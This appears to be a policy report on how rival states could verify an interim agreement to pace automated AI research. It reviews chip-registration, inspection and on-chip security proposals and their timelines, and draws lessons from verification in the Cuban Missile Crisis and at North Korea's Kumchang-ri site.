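| 10,000 | 1 day | Day 1 | High |
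| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

The first-day deadline assumes that governments have already spent time locating the big sites and training staff. The schedule for small clusters also looks optimistic. The draft's legal text gives states 120 days to gather every cluster above the limit, but its timetable allows two years for those between 16 and 100.

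Scher and colleagues rely mainly on domestic authorities to find small clusters. These authorities can trace sales, watch the black market, pose as buyers or sellers, and require owners to report their chips. This should work reasonably well against a company hiding its chips but would do little if the government itself were hiding them, so the proposal adds challenge inspections, foreign intelligence and whistleblowers. It would also forbid states to split up clusters, link small ones together or rotate chips among sites to stay below the limit.

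Scattering 100,000 chips in groups of 16 would take 6,250 sites, all needing supplies and repairs. Groups of 100 would take 1,000 sites, each drawing about 140 kilowatts. The slow connections between groups would make a large training run very awkward but hinder research agents much less.

The 16-chip limit would also need to shrink if algorithms kept improving. If they became three times as efficient each year, the equivalent limit after three years would be less than one H100. The proposal would therefore ban research that would make AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify, and enforce the ban largely through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

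B has a reason to dislike the plan even if it has nothing to hide, because gathering chips into a few known places makes them easier to destroy. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it would help deter a state from breaking the agreement, but a state that has just received a threat against its data centers may see it as a danger.

The plan also aims to stop dangerous AI before anyone trains it. Scher and colleagues write that if a system that can automate much of AI research already exists, more invasive measures than theirs would be needed, and A may believe that B already has one.

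## Proposals for an interim deal in weeks, and how long the tools would take

The MIRI draft gives states 120 days to register their chip clusters, but A has given B two weeks. *The Scramble* (2026), an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in September, is about what a government could do in so little time. In its scenario, an American president who has become frightened of superintelligence calls the heads of the AI companies to the White House. The author expects that meeting to feel like the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement.

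### The plan in *The Scramble*

The government would spend two to four weeks getting a first, interim deal. The deal would probably put strict rules on data centers above a certain size, to delay the training of any model that could improve itself. The president could do most of this by executive action. The deal would give governments about three months to work out a durable agreement, bringing in Congress and other countries.

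The essay proposes limits that would bind only as companies approached unconstrained self-improvement, not a halt to AI research now. How to recognize that point is one of its open questions. American companies would sign a "Pacing Charter" setting out what they won't do and how they will check on one another. Signing would be voluntary, so the government wouldn't have to wait for Congress to pass a law, but a company could withdraw.

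For the first deal, the author would rely on tools that governments already trust: spies, satellites, inspectors and export data. Probably only a few data centers could carry out training runs that might lead to self-improving AI, so those sites would get the most scrutiny. Better tools would come from a crash program modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid vaccines.

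The essay estimates that fewer than 100 people work full time on AI verification. The author wouldn't be surprised if that number grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000 once a president took the problem seriously. The few people available now should therefore work on things a president could use on the first day, such as inspection procedures, satellite monitoring and chip accounting. Cryptographic proofs and elaborate chip security can wait until there is more money.

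This is a sensible way to use 100 people, but the comparison with vaccines is less encouraging than it looks, because Warp Speed's money sped up trials and manufacturing for designs that already existed. Moderna's vaccine entered human trials in March 2020, two months before the government announced the program. A crash program in AI verification could likewise speed up tools that already have working prototypes, but it would help much less with tools that don't. A hundredfold expansion would also mean recruiting up to 10,000 people, many of whom would spend much of the three months learning the subject.

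The plan is also more attractive to Washington than to Beijing. The author estimates that China is about six months behind and would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the United States stopped, partly because Chinese companies could no longer learn from new American models. Washington would therefore lose little of its lead in a three-month pause. The same estimates could lead Chinese officials to suspect that the deal was meant to keep them behind. The author says Washington has many "carrots and sticks" but does not say which ones it should use.

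### Slower estimates

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) say states can't yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but probably could within a few years of serious effort. One scheme would require purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centers and a separate data center, checked by both sides, where computers could examine sensitive records without revealing them. The report rates rules on data centers as verifiable after five years of serious effort, but a system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies only as "maybe" by then.

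Their standard is high because they are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty must cover that work. An interim deal could leave out military computing and allow intrusive visits, so a judgment of "not verifiable today" doesn't rule one out.

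The report does, however, cast doubt on the tools that *The Scramble* would start with. Harack and colleagues think satellites and spies can show the broad outline of another country's investment in chips and power, but can't reliably reveal what the chips are doing. An interim deal that relied on these tools could limit where B builds and how much power it uses, but it couldn't do much to limit research agents unless inspectors went inside or B switched the chips off.

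In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues estimate more specifically that ideal security features on AI chips, which could let outsiders monitor the chips remotely, would take two to five years to develop, while weaker but potentially workable ones would take only months. The estimate comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

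The CNAS report considers three kinds of opponent. The two-to-five-year figure applies to the middle one, a competent state that might secretly try to break the chip's security but would face major consequences if caught. That fairly describes B. But the figure is an expert judgment from January 2024, not an actual project's schedule, and it covers only security features on chips. The report's summary gives a somewhat different range, 18 months to four years of effort by leading firms, for the main technical challenge of making the hardware secure.

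In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that report, so they estimated that developing the features would still take two to five years. Producing new chips with the features might then take four more years, according to a CNAS estimate they cite. They are more hopeful about adding the features to existing chips, which they think could take one to two years if inspectors already know where the chips are.

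*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a post on a forecasting blog, uses the same CNAS report to reach a longer estimate. It allows four to eight years to develop chips that could withstand open attack by a state, then three to five years to replace the chips at major data centers. It subtracts a year for recent progress and arrives at 2032 to 2037. Chips that merely show signs of tampering, backed by occasional inspections, might be widespread by 2029 to 2033. The post also describes a promising open-source design that received about $4 million in late 2024, produced an early prototype and then stalled. Estimates that assume serious effort may be too optimistic if work like this is not continued.

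Tools that don't depend on new chips are further along, though few have estimated completion dates. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, hosted by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, two AI safety organizations. One of the most practical goals was proving which model a data center is running. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that checks a model's work by rerunning it, allowing for small random differences between runs. Some current chips can attest to the software they are running, but they offer little protection against an expert with physical access, which B would have. Cryptographic proofs avoid that weakness, but have historically taken many orders of magnitude more computing than the work they check.

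### What could be ready when

The estimates below measure different things. Some are deadlines in a proposal, some are forecasts, and the one for outside evaluators comes from experience.

| Ready in | Tool | Source | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | Seals, cameras and chip counts at known sites | Scher and Thiergart, who think governments could start immediately | Reveals nothing about other sites |
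| Days or weeks | A list of the largest data centers | Scher and colleagues | Smaller sites are harder to find |
| Two to four weeks | A first deal checked by spies, satellites, inspectors and export data | *The Scramble* | Little evidence of what the chips are doing, except where inspectors go |
| About three months | Outside evaluators inside a willing company | Transluce, which waited more than eleven weeks to start at OpenAI | A rival's inspectors would be less welcome |
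| Four months | A register of all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Scher and colleagues | Depends heavily on B's own authorities |
| Months | Software updates using security features already on chips | *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Weak against a state that controls the chips |
| A few years | Purpose-built monitors and a jointly checked data center | Harack and colleagues | Needs large investment from states |
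| Two to five years | Chips that resist a state afraid of being caught | CNAS, as Scher and colleagues report it | Installing them takes another one to four years |
| Four to eight years | Chips that resist open attack by a state | *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, based on CNAS | Replacing old chips takes another three to five years |
| No date, but prototypes exist | Reruns of declared work, and power sensors | *AViD Workshop 2026* | Little testing at full scale |

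The simplest tools are already in wide use. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. Two governments that agreed to seal a data center could probably find the seals within days, but they would have more trouble finding inspectors.

### Since the July letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The letter has over 1,300 signatories, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). IFP examined the letter's argument and found evidence that companies are moving toward full automation of AI research, but less evidence about how much this would speed up AI progress or how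 dangerous it would be.

IFP proposes a narrower meaning for "pacing". Governments and companies would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky. A company that crossed that line would move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading the use of existing AI. Progress might still be much faster than today. But governments can't yet check whether another country is following such a precise rule. IFP says a reliable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data center shutdowns, so without better tools, pacing could amount to a pause.

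Engineers have made some progress since the letter. In Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, two companies describe their current work:

- Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that copies the network traffic of a rack of Nvidia H200 servers and reruns some of the work to check it.
- Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a testbed in which a government-funded team attacks verification tools on racks of H100 servers. The attackers control the test plan and publish the results, including failures.

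Both projects are much smaller than what A would need to check, since a site with 100,000 chips has more than a thousand racks. The companies also ask governments and AI developers which claims they most want to verify. Engineers can build a device to show that chips are only running finished models, or that a developer is following an agreed training plan, but each purpose may need its own device.

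IFP wants a consortium, led by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI industry, to set such goals and pay for the work. A single modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions. A small nonprofit would struggle to pay that much, but a government preparing to attack a data center could easily afford it.

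IFP also proposes a contest in which each team controls a small cluster and signs mock agreements with the others. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that someone else had cheated. The results would help A estimate *d*, the chance that inspectors would find a project that exists. A's decision depends heavily on *d*, and at the moment A would mostly have to guess it.

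IFP says that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification, and calls even that count optimistic. *The Scramble* gives a higher figure, possibly because it uses a broader category. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes an earlier meeting of about 40 people in Berkeley who also thought the field was short of talent and money.

The proposals all call for more work on verification, but they disagree about what should come first. *The Scramble* argues that developing complicated hardware before the crisis is a poor use of scarce effort, while IFP wants to start on it now. The scarcity argument applies to people who could be writing inspection procedures instead, but chip designers probably couldn't do that. Chips also take a long time to design and manufacture, and a president can't recover the lost years. It would make sense to start the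 slowest hardware projects now, while inspection experts prepare for the first month.

### A joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers

On November 24, 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers. It draws lessons from the two countries' past cooperation and examines how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. An inspector could check the claim "this site will do no training before March" but not "we will develop AI responsibly."

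They discuss three complementary approaches to checking such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Roughly, oversight would mean people examining a company's work, proof would be technical evidence that a claim is true, and infrastructure would be checking tools built into chips and data centers. On that reading, an interim deal would rely almost entirely on oversight, and the other two approaches would mostly have to wait.

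Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding acceptable ones will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. They don't present their work as a plan ready for a crisis. They also consider how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust. That could matter a great deal in a standoff, because each country would hesitate to accept a meter designed by the other.

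The list of authors is also encouraging, because it includes a dozen people from several countries. Cankaya reports that participants at the Berkeley meeting found essentially no community in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties. The dozen authors are not a diplomatic channel, but in a crisis each government would at least have someone to call who had already discussed the subject with the other side.

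### Would the tools arrive in time?

According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that companies will fully automate AI research by 2028. In a simple forecast based on recent trends, METR projects that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Researchers still disagree about how much AI progress has already sped up. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its recent Mythos models began a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's tests showed no speedup as of August 2026.

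The 2032 forecast is less reassuring than it sounds, because research could speed up a great deal well before AI did 99 percent of the work, and A wouldn't wait for AI to handle the last few tasks.

If governments began a serious effort now, strong on-chip tools would be ready between the end of 2028 and the end of 2031, according to the two-to-five-year estimate. Fitting them to existing chips would take another year or two. If the companies' leaders are right about 2028, or if automation comes sooner, the crisis would probably come before the tools were ready.

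An interim deal would have to last until the tools were ready. A three-month deal would need seven renewals to last two years and 19 to last five. Meanwhile, the AI would change. IFP cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, the length would grow about elevenfold in two years and several hundredfold in five, unless the deal slowed progress. A tool designed for 2026 models might check for the wrong thing by the time engineers finished it.

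*The Scramble* suggests that capable AI could also speed up work on verification. It should help most with software, such as programs that examine logs or search for security flaws, and less with chips, which still have to be made in factories. A and B would also need to trust the AI that did the work.

### Is a weak first deal worth having?

A weak deal, like an early inspection, could prevent a strike that would happen before a stronger deal was ready. The harm from cheating during a short deal may also be limited. Suppose both sides stop for three months, and B could otherwise improve its AI at twice its usual pace. If B secretly kept its whole program going, it would gain six months of ordinary progress, about the size of China's current lag in *The Scramble*. But B couldn't hide its whole program. If it hid 5 percent of its chips and progress were proportional to chips, it would gain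 about nine days. The true gain could be several times larger, because B would use the hidden chips for its most promising work, but it would still be far short of six months unless B's AI were already good enough to find much better methods with few chips.

A temporary arrangement risks becoming permanent. War on the Rocks, an online defense publication, compares limits on AI to the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. The negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban, so the treaty left out underground tests, because banning those would have required intrusive checks. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature only in 1996 and has never entered into force.

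The 1963 treaty was still useful because it moved its members' tests underground, which greatly reduced radioactive fallout. A week after it took effect, the United States launched its first satellites for detecting nuclear explosions in space. An AI deal with the same kind of gap might be much less useful, because it would probably cover large training sites, which outsiders can see, and leave out the research agents that A may fear most.

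Scher and colleagues suggest starting with the largest sites, but they acknowledge that introducing a deal in stages could give a state more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret sites. B would know which sites inspectors would reach last.

Their draft would reduce the danger that weak monitoring lasts by requiring owners to switch off any chips whose compliance inspectors can't confirm, and to let inspectors verify that those chips stay off. B would then want better tools, because each one might let it turn some chips back on. If B could keep its chips running under weak monitoring, it would have less reason to help improve the monitoring, and if it were cheating, it would prefer that the tools never worked.

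For three months, the rule would be easiest to bear at the few sites that could train the most dangerous models. A would still have to decide whether to tolerate B's agents at the other sites or demand limits on those agents that nobody could check well.

*The Scramble* also leaves open what should end the deal and who should approve it. It warns that whoever benefits from restarting, or from never restarting, could take control of the decision. A and B would need to settle this before signing. Otherwise, if the better tools weren't ready after three months, they would be arguing about it while A still had its strike plans in place.

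## Cuba, 1962: missiles withdrawn without inspectors on the island

The Cuban Missile Crisis, the 13 days that *The Scramble* uses as a comparison, ended on October 28, 1962, when the Soviet Union promised to take its missiles out of Cuba. Checking the withdrawal took much of November, and the United States never got the inspections on the island that it had demanded.

In the autumn of 1962, the Soviet Union secretly shipped medium-range nuclear missiles to Cuba. An American U-2 spy plane photographed them on October 14, and on October 24 the US Navy began a blockade of weapons shipments, called a "quarantine". The United States accused Cuba, but the missiles belonged to Cuba's patron, the Soviet Union, which offered to withdraw them.

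### A promise about someone else's country

On the evening of October 27, President Kennedy asked Khrushchev first to stop work on the bases and make the weapons inoperable "under effective United Nations arrangements" (*Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*, 1962). That night his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that if the Soviets didn't remove the missiles, the United States would. According to *Cordon of Steel*, a US Navy history (Utz, 1993), the Joint Chiefs of Staff had just proposed air strikes by October 29 and an invasion a week later.

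The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, answered the next morning over Radio Moscow. He said he had ordered his officers to dismantle the weapons, crate them and return them, and that he was prepared to let United Nations representatives verify the dismantling (*Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*). A Soviet commander later said that the order reached the troops early that afternoon and that they started work at 5 p.m., according to Chang and Kornbluh (1998), whose chronology draws on declassified documents. The Joint Chiefs warned American commanders that the offer might be an attempt to gain time.

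Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, was furious that Khrushchev hadn't consulted him. U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, flew to Havana on October 30 and suggested inspection by a UN team on the ground, by UN reconnaissance planes, or by the Red Cross. Castro rejected all three as attempts to humiliate Cuba. On November 8 U Thant proposed that five ambassadors already posted to Havana do the inspecting, and Cuba refused that too.

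Khrushchev had offered access to territory he didn't govern. A government that rents computing power in another country could make the same mistake if it promised to open those data centers to inspectors.

### Cameras and decks

On the evening of October 31, after U Thant's mission failed, Kennedy ordered low-level reconnaissance flights to resume. Earlier pictures had been ambiguous because the Soviets had taken some launch equipment off the pads but were still building and camouflaging support facilities. The photographs of November 1 were much clearer. Chang and Kornbluh report that they showed every medium-range site bulldozed and its missiles gone, though Utz says only that the Soviets had removed many of the missiles. So Washington had good evidence of its own four days after the offer.

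Aerial verification came quickly because the Americans already had the planes and earlier photographs to compare, and didn't wait for Cuba's permission. Flying without permission was dangerous. On October 27 a missile had brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, and Castro kept threatening to destroy any plane that entered Cuban airspace. In early December, Kennedy's advisers decided that if Cuba or the Soviets shot down another U-2, the United States should attack one or more of the antiaircraft missile sites. The flights, which were the main substitute for inspectors, could therefore have started fighting.

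Photographs of empty launch sites couldn't show that the missiles had left the island. On November 4 the Soviet negotiator, Vasily Kuznetsov, had lunch at the Connecticut home of his American counterpart, John McCloy, and proposed a way to check. The Soviets would hand over a schedule of departures and carry the missiles on deck, where American ships could come alongside and look. Kuznetsov also wanted an end to the quarantine, formal guarantees against invasion, and UN observers in the United States as well as in Cuba. The Americans took up the inspections at sea and put off the rest.

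A table in the CIA's *Khrushchev's Miscalculated Risk* (1964), a declassified staff study, lists eight ships that left Cuba between November 5 and 9 with 42 missiles. Kuznetsov told the Americans on November 8 that all 42 had gone, but according to the table, three ships carrying 15 of them sailed on November 9.

In Utz's account of the inspections, the State Department chose meeting points, and Navy ships steamed alongside to photograph the cargo. Most Soviet captains cooperated, but the master of the *Volgoles*, with seven missiles aboard, refused several requests to take off the tarpaulins. The American captain's report reached the United Nations, where Soviet diplomats suggested that he wait a little and ask again. When he did, the crew promptly uncovered the missiles. Another Soviet captain protested by loudspeaker that an American destroyer was too close, and declined its commander's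 invitation to lunch.

According to the CIA study, the Soviets had a practical reason to use the decks, since no ships with large enough hatches were nearby, but there were also signs that they wanted to be seen leaving. They left missiles in the open at the ports, even though warehouses were available, and visibly wrecked the launch areas.

The Soviets supplied the total of 42 missiles against which the count was checked, so the count was only as reliable as that figure. At *The President's News Conference* of November 20, Kennedy could say only that the figure "closely corresponded to our own information". Compute accounting has the same weakness, because its results depend on the starting total. This mattered less in Cuba because the Americans had been photographing the launch sites, and a missile held back would have needed a launch site.

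### The bombers

Khrushchev had promised to remove "the arms which you described as offensive", and the two governments soon disagreed about what those were. The Americans wanted the Soviet Union's 42 Il-28 light bombers removed as well. Kennedy's quarantine order had covered bombers, but the argument in October had been almost entirely about missiles. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, was supposed to give the Soviets a list on November 1. He and McCloy apparently forgot, and sent it the next day.

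Washington's list of weapons to be withdrawn included bombers, warheads and a class of small missile boats. Khrushchev called it a new demand. Washington dropped the boats from the list to concentrate on the bombers, which Soviet crews were still assembling. On November 12 Khrushchev gave his "gentleman's word" that the bombers would be withdrawn later. Kennedy was willing to rely on that if they left within 30 days, but Khrushchev wanted two or three months.

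The crisis then began to escalate again. On November 16 the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that 100,000 Army troops, 40,000 Marines and 14,500 paratroopers were ready to invade. They wanted to cut off Cuba's oil if there was no progress, and to be prepared to bomb the bombers if that failed. Kennedy's advisers had also listed, as a last resort, provoking an attack on American reconnaissance planes and responding with strikes on the bombers and other targets. An accused state can therefore have reason to fear that inspectors will supply an excuse for war.

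McCloy told Kuznetsov that Kennedy needed an answer on the bombers before his news conference at 6 p.m. on November 20. Castro withdrew his objection to their removal on the 19th, and on the 20th Khrushchev agreed to remove them within a month. Kennedy announced that evening that he had ordered an end to the quarantine, 23 days after Khrushchev's first offer.

Kennedy lifted the quarantine before any bomber had left. His *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* the next day said he had done so because of Khrushchev's "welcome assurance". The last bombers left by December 7 on the decks of three ships, in view of the Americans. Accepting the promise was less risky than it sounds, because the bombers were easy to see and the Navy could have resumed the quarantine.

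### Why Washington settled for less

Kennedy had asked for UN inspection on the ground but got photographs, a count of the missiles at sea and some Soviet assurances. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, which condenses the declassified American record, suggests several reasons. The Soviets couldn't get Castro's consent. McCloy and former President Eisenhower both favored a quick settlement that relied on overflights and other intelligence, and neither expected much from UN inspectors. John McCone, the director of the CIA, objected that Soviet antiaircraft missiles could keep American planes from detecting a second deployment, but he lost the argument.

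Kennedy also had something to gain from leaving the deal unfinished. He had offered not to invade Cuba in exchange for a verified withdrawal, and without verification he could keep that promise vague. On November 20 he said there would be "peace in the Caribbean" if offensive weapons stayed out under adequate verification and Cuba didn't export aggression. Cuba lost a firmer guarantee because Castro refused inspections, though he said he wouldn't have believed one.

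According to the State Department's summary, Kennedy agreed on November 21 to abandon the demand for ground inspection. The change seems to have been slow to reach New York, where Stevenson and McCloy were still protesting instructions to pursue the demand on December 5. They warned that the longer they asked for inspectors, the more the public would think inspectors had been the goal and see a success as a failure.

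Washington's other concession was secret. On October 27 Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the American missiles in Turkey would be gone in four or five months, but that this could not be part of a deal. On October 29 Dobrynin brought Kennedy a letter setting out the arrangement, and Kennedy made him take it back the next day. The Soviets had to trust an unwritten promise that the Americans were ready to deny. In January 1963 Turkey and Italy announced that the American missiles in their countries would be removed.

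The United States and the Soviet Union never signed a settlement. On January 7, 1963, they sent U Thant a joint letter saying they hadn't resolved every problem but had made enough progress to stop negotiating at the UN.

The United States did not invade Cuba, but it continued covert operations against the country. A CIA sabotage team blew up a Cuban industrial facility on November 8, 1962, while Soviet ships were still taking the missiles home, and such operations continued in 1963.

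### What the Americans didn't know to look for

The missiles were useless as nuclear weapons without their warheads, and nobody outside the Soviet government counted those. American intelligence never detected any warheads in Cuba, and in 1964 the CIA's analysts still couldn't say whether any had arrived. They rightly suspected that the freighter *Aleksandrovsk* had carried some. It was the only ship in the buildup that had sailed from a Soviet Arctic naval port and gone back to one. *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle* (Norris, 2012) reports that it left Cuba on November 5 with 60 missile warheads.

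Soviet forces in Cuba also had 98 tactical warheads, meant for use on or near a battlefield. The National Security Archive (2013), a research group at George Washington University, traced their history through Soviet military documents. Eighty were for short-range cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and six for specially fitted Il-28 bombers. The last six count against the CIA's 1964 conclusion that the Il-28s were obsolescent aircraft meant for the Cuban air force and had little to do with the Soviet nuclear force. They also show that Kennedy had better reason to insist on removing the bombers than the CIA's analysts later thought.

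| Weapons in Cuba or its ports | Number | What the Americans could check | Left Cuba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-range missiles | 42 | Photographed on land, counted at sea | November 5–9 |
| Warheads for those missiles | 36 | Nothing beyond Soviet statements | November 5 |
| Warheads for longer-range missiles that never arrived | 24 | Nothing beyond Soviet statements | November 5 |
| Il-28 bombers | 42 | Photographed on land, watched at sea | By December 7 |
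| Tactical nuclear warheads | 98 | Nothing, because they didn't know about them | December 1 |

At his news conference on November 20, Kennedy passed on a Soviet statement that all nuclear weapons had left Cuba, but all 98 tactical warheads were still there. Moscow had intended to leave them there, since neither leader's letters had mentioned them, and to train Cubans to use the weapons that carried them.

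The Soviet Union dropped its plan to give Cuba tactical nuclear weapons because of Castro. In mid-November he ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American planes, and he sent word to his UN representative that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet envoy in Havana, decided that the Cubans could not be trusted with warheads. On November 22 he told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law forbade the transfer. The Archive's editors think he probably invented the law. Castro asked to hide the weapons in caves, but Mikoyan refused. Soviet troops began moving them to port on November 25, and the *Arkhangelsk* sailed with them on December 1. American intelligence did not know what the ship was carrying.

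Inspectors on the ground might not have found the warheads. Mikoyan had told Castro on November 13 that it would be practically impossible for them to do so. He was trying to reassure an angry ally and may have exaggerated, so a team free to enter Soviet camps might have done better than he claimed. But American planes had photographed the Luna launchers as early as October 25, and planners had discounted the possibility that the launchers had nuclear warheads. Inspectors sent to confirm the removal of the long-range missiles would probably have made the same assumption.

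This mistake would have mattered most if Kennedy had invaded. On October 27, Moscow forbade its officers to use the tactical weapons without orders, but they were physically able to. The American troops who rehearsed an invasion in mid-November could have landed among nuclear weapons that their commanders didn't believe were there. Almost 43,000 Soviet troops were also on the island, while the usual American estimate was about 22,000. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, learned about the tactical warheads at a conference in Havana in 1992.

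An accuser that relies on outside observation may therefore misjudge the consequences of an attack as well as the need for one. If B had a hidden AI project, a strike on its known data centers could leave that project running and give B a strong reason to speed it up.

Cuba is still an encouraging case, because a rough, improvised check satisfied a government that was ready to go to war. The check worked because the missiles were large and had to leave by sea, where sailors on nearby ships could count them. Outsiders may be able to count B's data centers in a similar way, but they can't measure the computation inside them.

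## North Korea, 1998–99: one suspected site opened to American visitors

The missiles in Cuba stood in the open, where American planes could photograph them. In the late 1990s, American satellites could photograph workers tunneling into a mountain at Kumchang-ri, North Korea, but the images couldn't show what the tunnels were for. The United States asked to look inside, and North Korea agreed after months of argument.

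### The suspicion

Under the Agreed Framework, an October 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea had already frozen the reactor and plutonium plant at its Yongbyon nuclear center, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was monitoring the freeze. In return, North Korea was to receive two new power reactors and, until the first was ready, 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year.

The halt covered the sites known to outsiders, who therefore feared a hidden project. Niksch, of the Congressional Research Service, writes in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001) that American agencies noticed the tunnels in the second half of 1996. A year later, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wrote that it hadn't determined the site's function, but that it "possibly could be a nuclear weapons-related facility by 2003."

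The *New York Times* made the accusation public on August 17, 1998. Intelligence agencies had been discussing the find for a couple of weeks before someone leaked it, according to an insider quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August, 1998* (1998).

The institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* (1998) summarizes the newspaper's story, in which officials described thousands of workers digging and guessed that the project would take two to six years. One senior official conceded that North Korea hadn't yet broken the 1994 deal, because there was no evidence it had begun pouring cement for a reactor or a plutonium plant.

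The evidence was suggestive at best. South Korean reports described a high-voltage fence around an artificial lake and a large military guard, and FAS's *Kumchangni* says the excavation was big enough for a 200-megawatt reactor. But North Korea put many things underground, as Kenneth Quinones, a former State Department official who had traveled widely there, pointed out in 1998. He urged Washington to inspect the site before drawing conclusions (Quinones, in *North Korea's Underground Construction*).

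Joel Wit was the State Department official in charge of carrying out the 1994 deal. In *What I Learned Leading America's 1st Nuclear Inspection in North Korea* (2019), he recalls that the DIA was almost alone in finding the evidence damning, while the CIA and others thought it circumstantial. He writes that Washington had to ask to see the site whether or not the suspicion was right, because the uncertainty helped people who wanted to end the deal.

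Those people gained support on August 31, when North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. Congress threatened to stop paying for the fuel oil. The Clinton administration told North Korea that refusing access would endanger the whole agreement, according to *U.S. Bilateral Food Assistance to North Korea Had Mixed Results* (2000), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. That was a serious threat to a country in famine, though much milder than threatening to bomb the site.

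### The price of access

The American envoy, Charles Kartman, left Pyongyang in November 1998 without acceptable terms after 12 hours of talks, the Los Angeles Times reported in *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site*. North Korea denied that the site was nuclear. In December its officials insisted they used it to store food, and they asked for $300 million to let the Americans in, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. That was more than twice the value of all American aid to North Korea in 1998.

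After four rounds of talks, the United States and North Korea announced an agreement on March 16, 1999. According to the text in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-North Korea Agreement on Suspect Site* (1999), North Korea had "decided to provide the United States satisfactory access" by inviting a delegation in May and allowing more visits later, and the United States had "decided to take a step to improve political and economic relations." The statement didn't connect the two decisions. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States had not agreed to pay compensation and that its step was a pilot agricultural project.

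North Korea also insisted on calling the inspection a "visit". In 1993 the IAEA had demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, and North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Inviting visitors was easier for a government that saw inspections as an attack on its sovereignty.

How much the United States paid is unclear. The agricultural project provided 100,000 tons of food and 1,000 tons of seed potatoes, though bad weather and late planting ruined most of the potato crop. American officials told the GAO that North Korea saw the project partly as compensation for opening the site. Niksch describes the price as at least 500,000 tons of food. NTI counts 600,000 tons and values it at about $300 million, which would match the original demand.

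The food aid totals depend on how one counts. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin 2005) shows that American food aid rose from 200,000 tons in 1998 to about 695,000 tons in 1999, then fell to 265,000 tons in 2000. Manyin values the 1999 food at $222 million, and at that price NTI's 600,000 tons would be worth about $190 million. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* gives 500,000 tons for 1998 and 600,000 for 1999, which would make the increase much smaller. North Korea was starving, so some of the food would surely have gone there anyway.

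Even the highest estimate looks like a reasonable price for keeping the freeze, because the two larger reactors North Korea had stopped building could have produced enough plutonium for nearly 30 bombs a year, according to an American estimate cited by Niksch. Payment also makes it easier for an innocent state to accept the risks of letting foreigners in.

The drawback is that a state can profit from looking guilty. When the site was first reported, the political scientist Joseph Nye suggested that North Korea's leader might want the complex as a bargaining chip. American agencies were watching at least ten other suspicious sites. At the price North Korea first asked, access to ten more would have cost $3 billion.

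In an AI standoff, B would probably ask for something other than food, most obviously easier access to advanced chips. If A agreed, it would get to inspect one data center but would help B fill others. Tariff cuts or the release of frozen money would be safer for A.

### Three days at the mountain

The American team reached the site on May 20, 1999, and finished on the evening of May 22. The State Department counted 14 members, while Wit, who led the team, remembers ten inspectors. The team included scientists from American nuclear weapons laboratories, but intelligence analysts dominated it. Washington tried to disguise the analysts by giving the team new diplomatic passports, but a North Korean escort privately asked Wit why every passport except his was new.

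The North Koreans therefore had some reason to suspect spying. Talks on the ground rules almost collapsed because the North Koreans thought a laser device for measuring the tunnels was for gathering intelligence. One night, soldiers heard beeping from the Americans' equipment locker and took it for a hidden transmitter, but the sound came from a dying battery.

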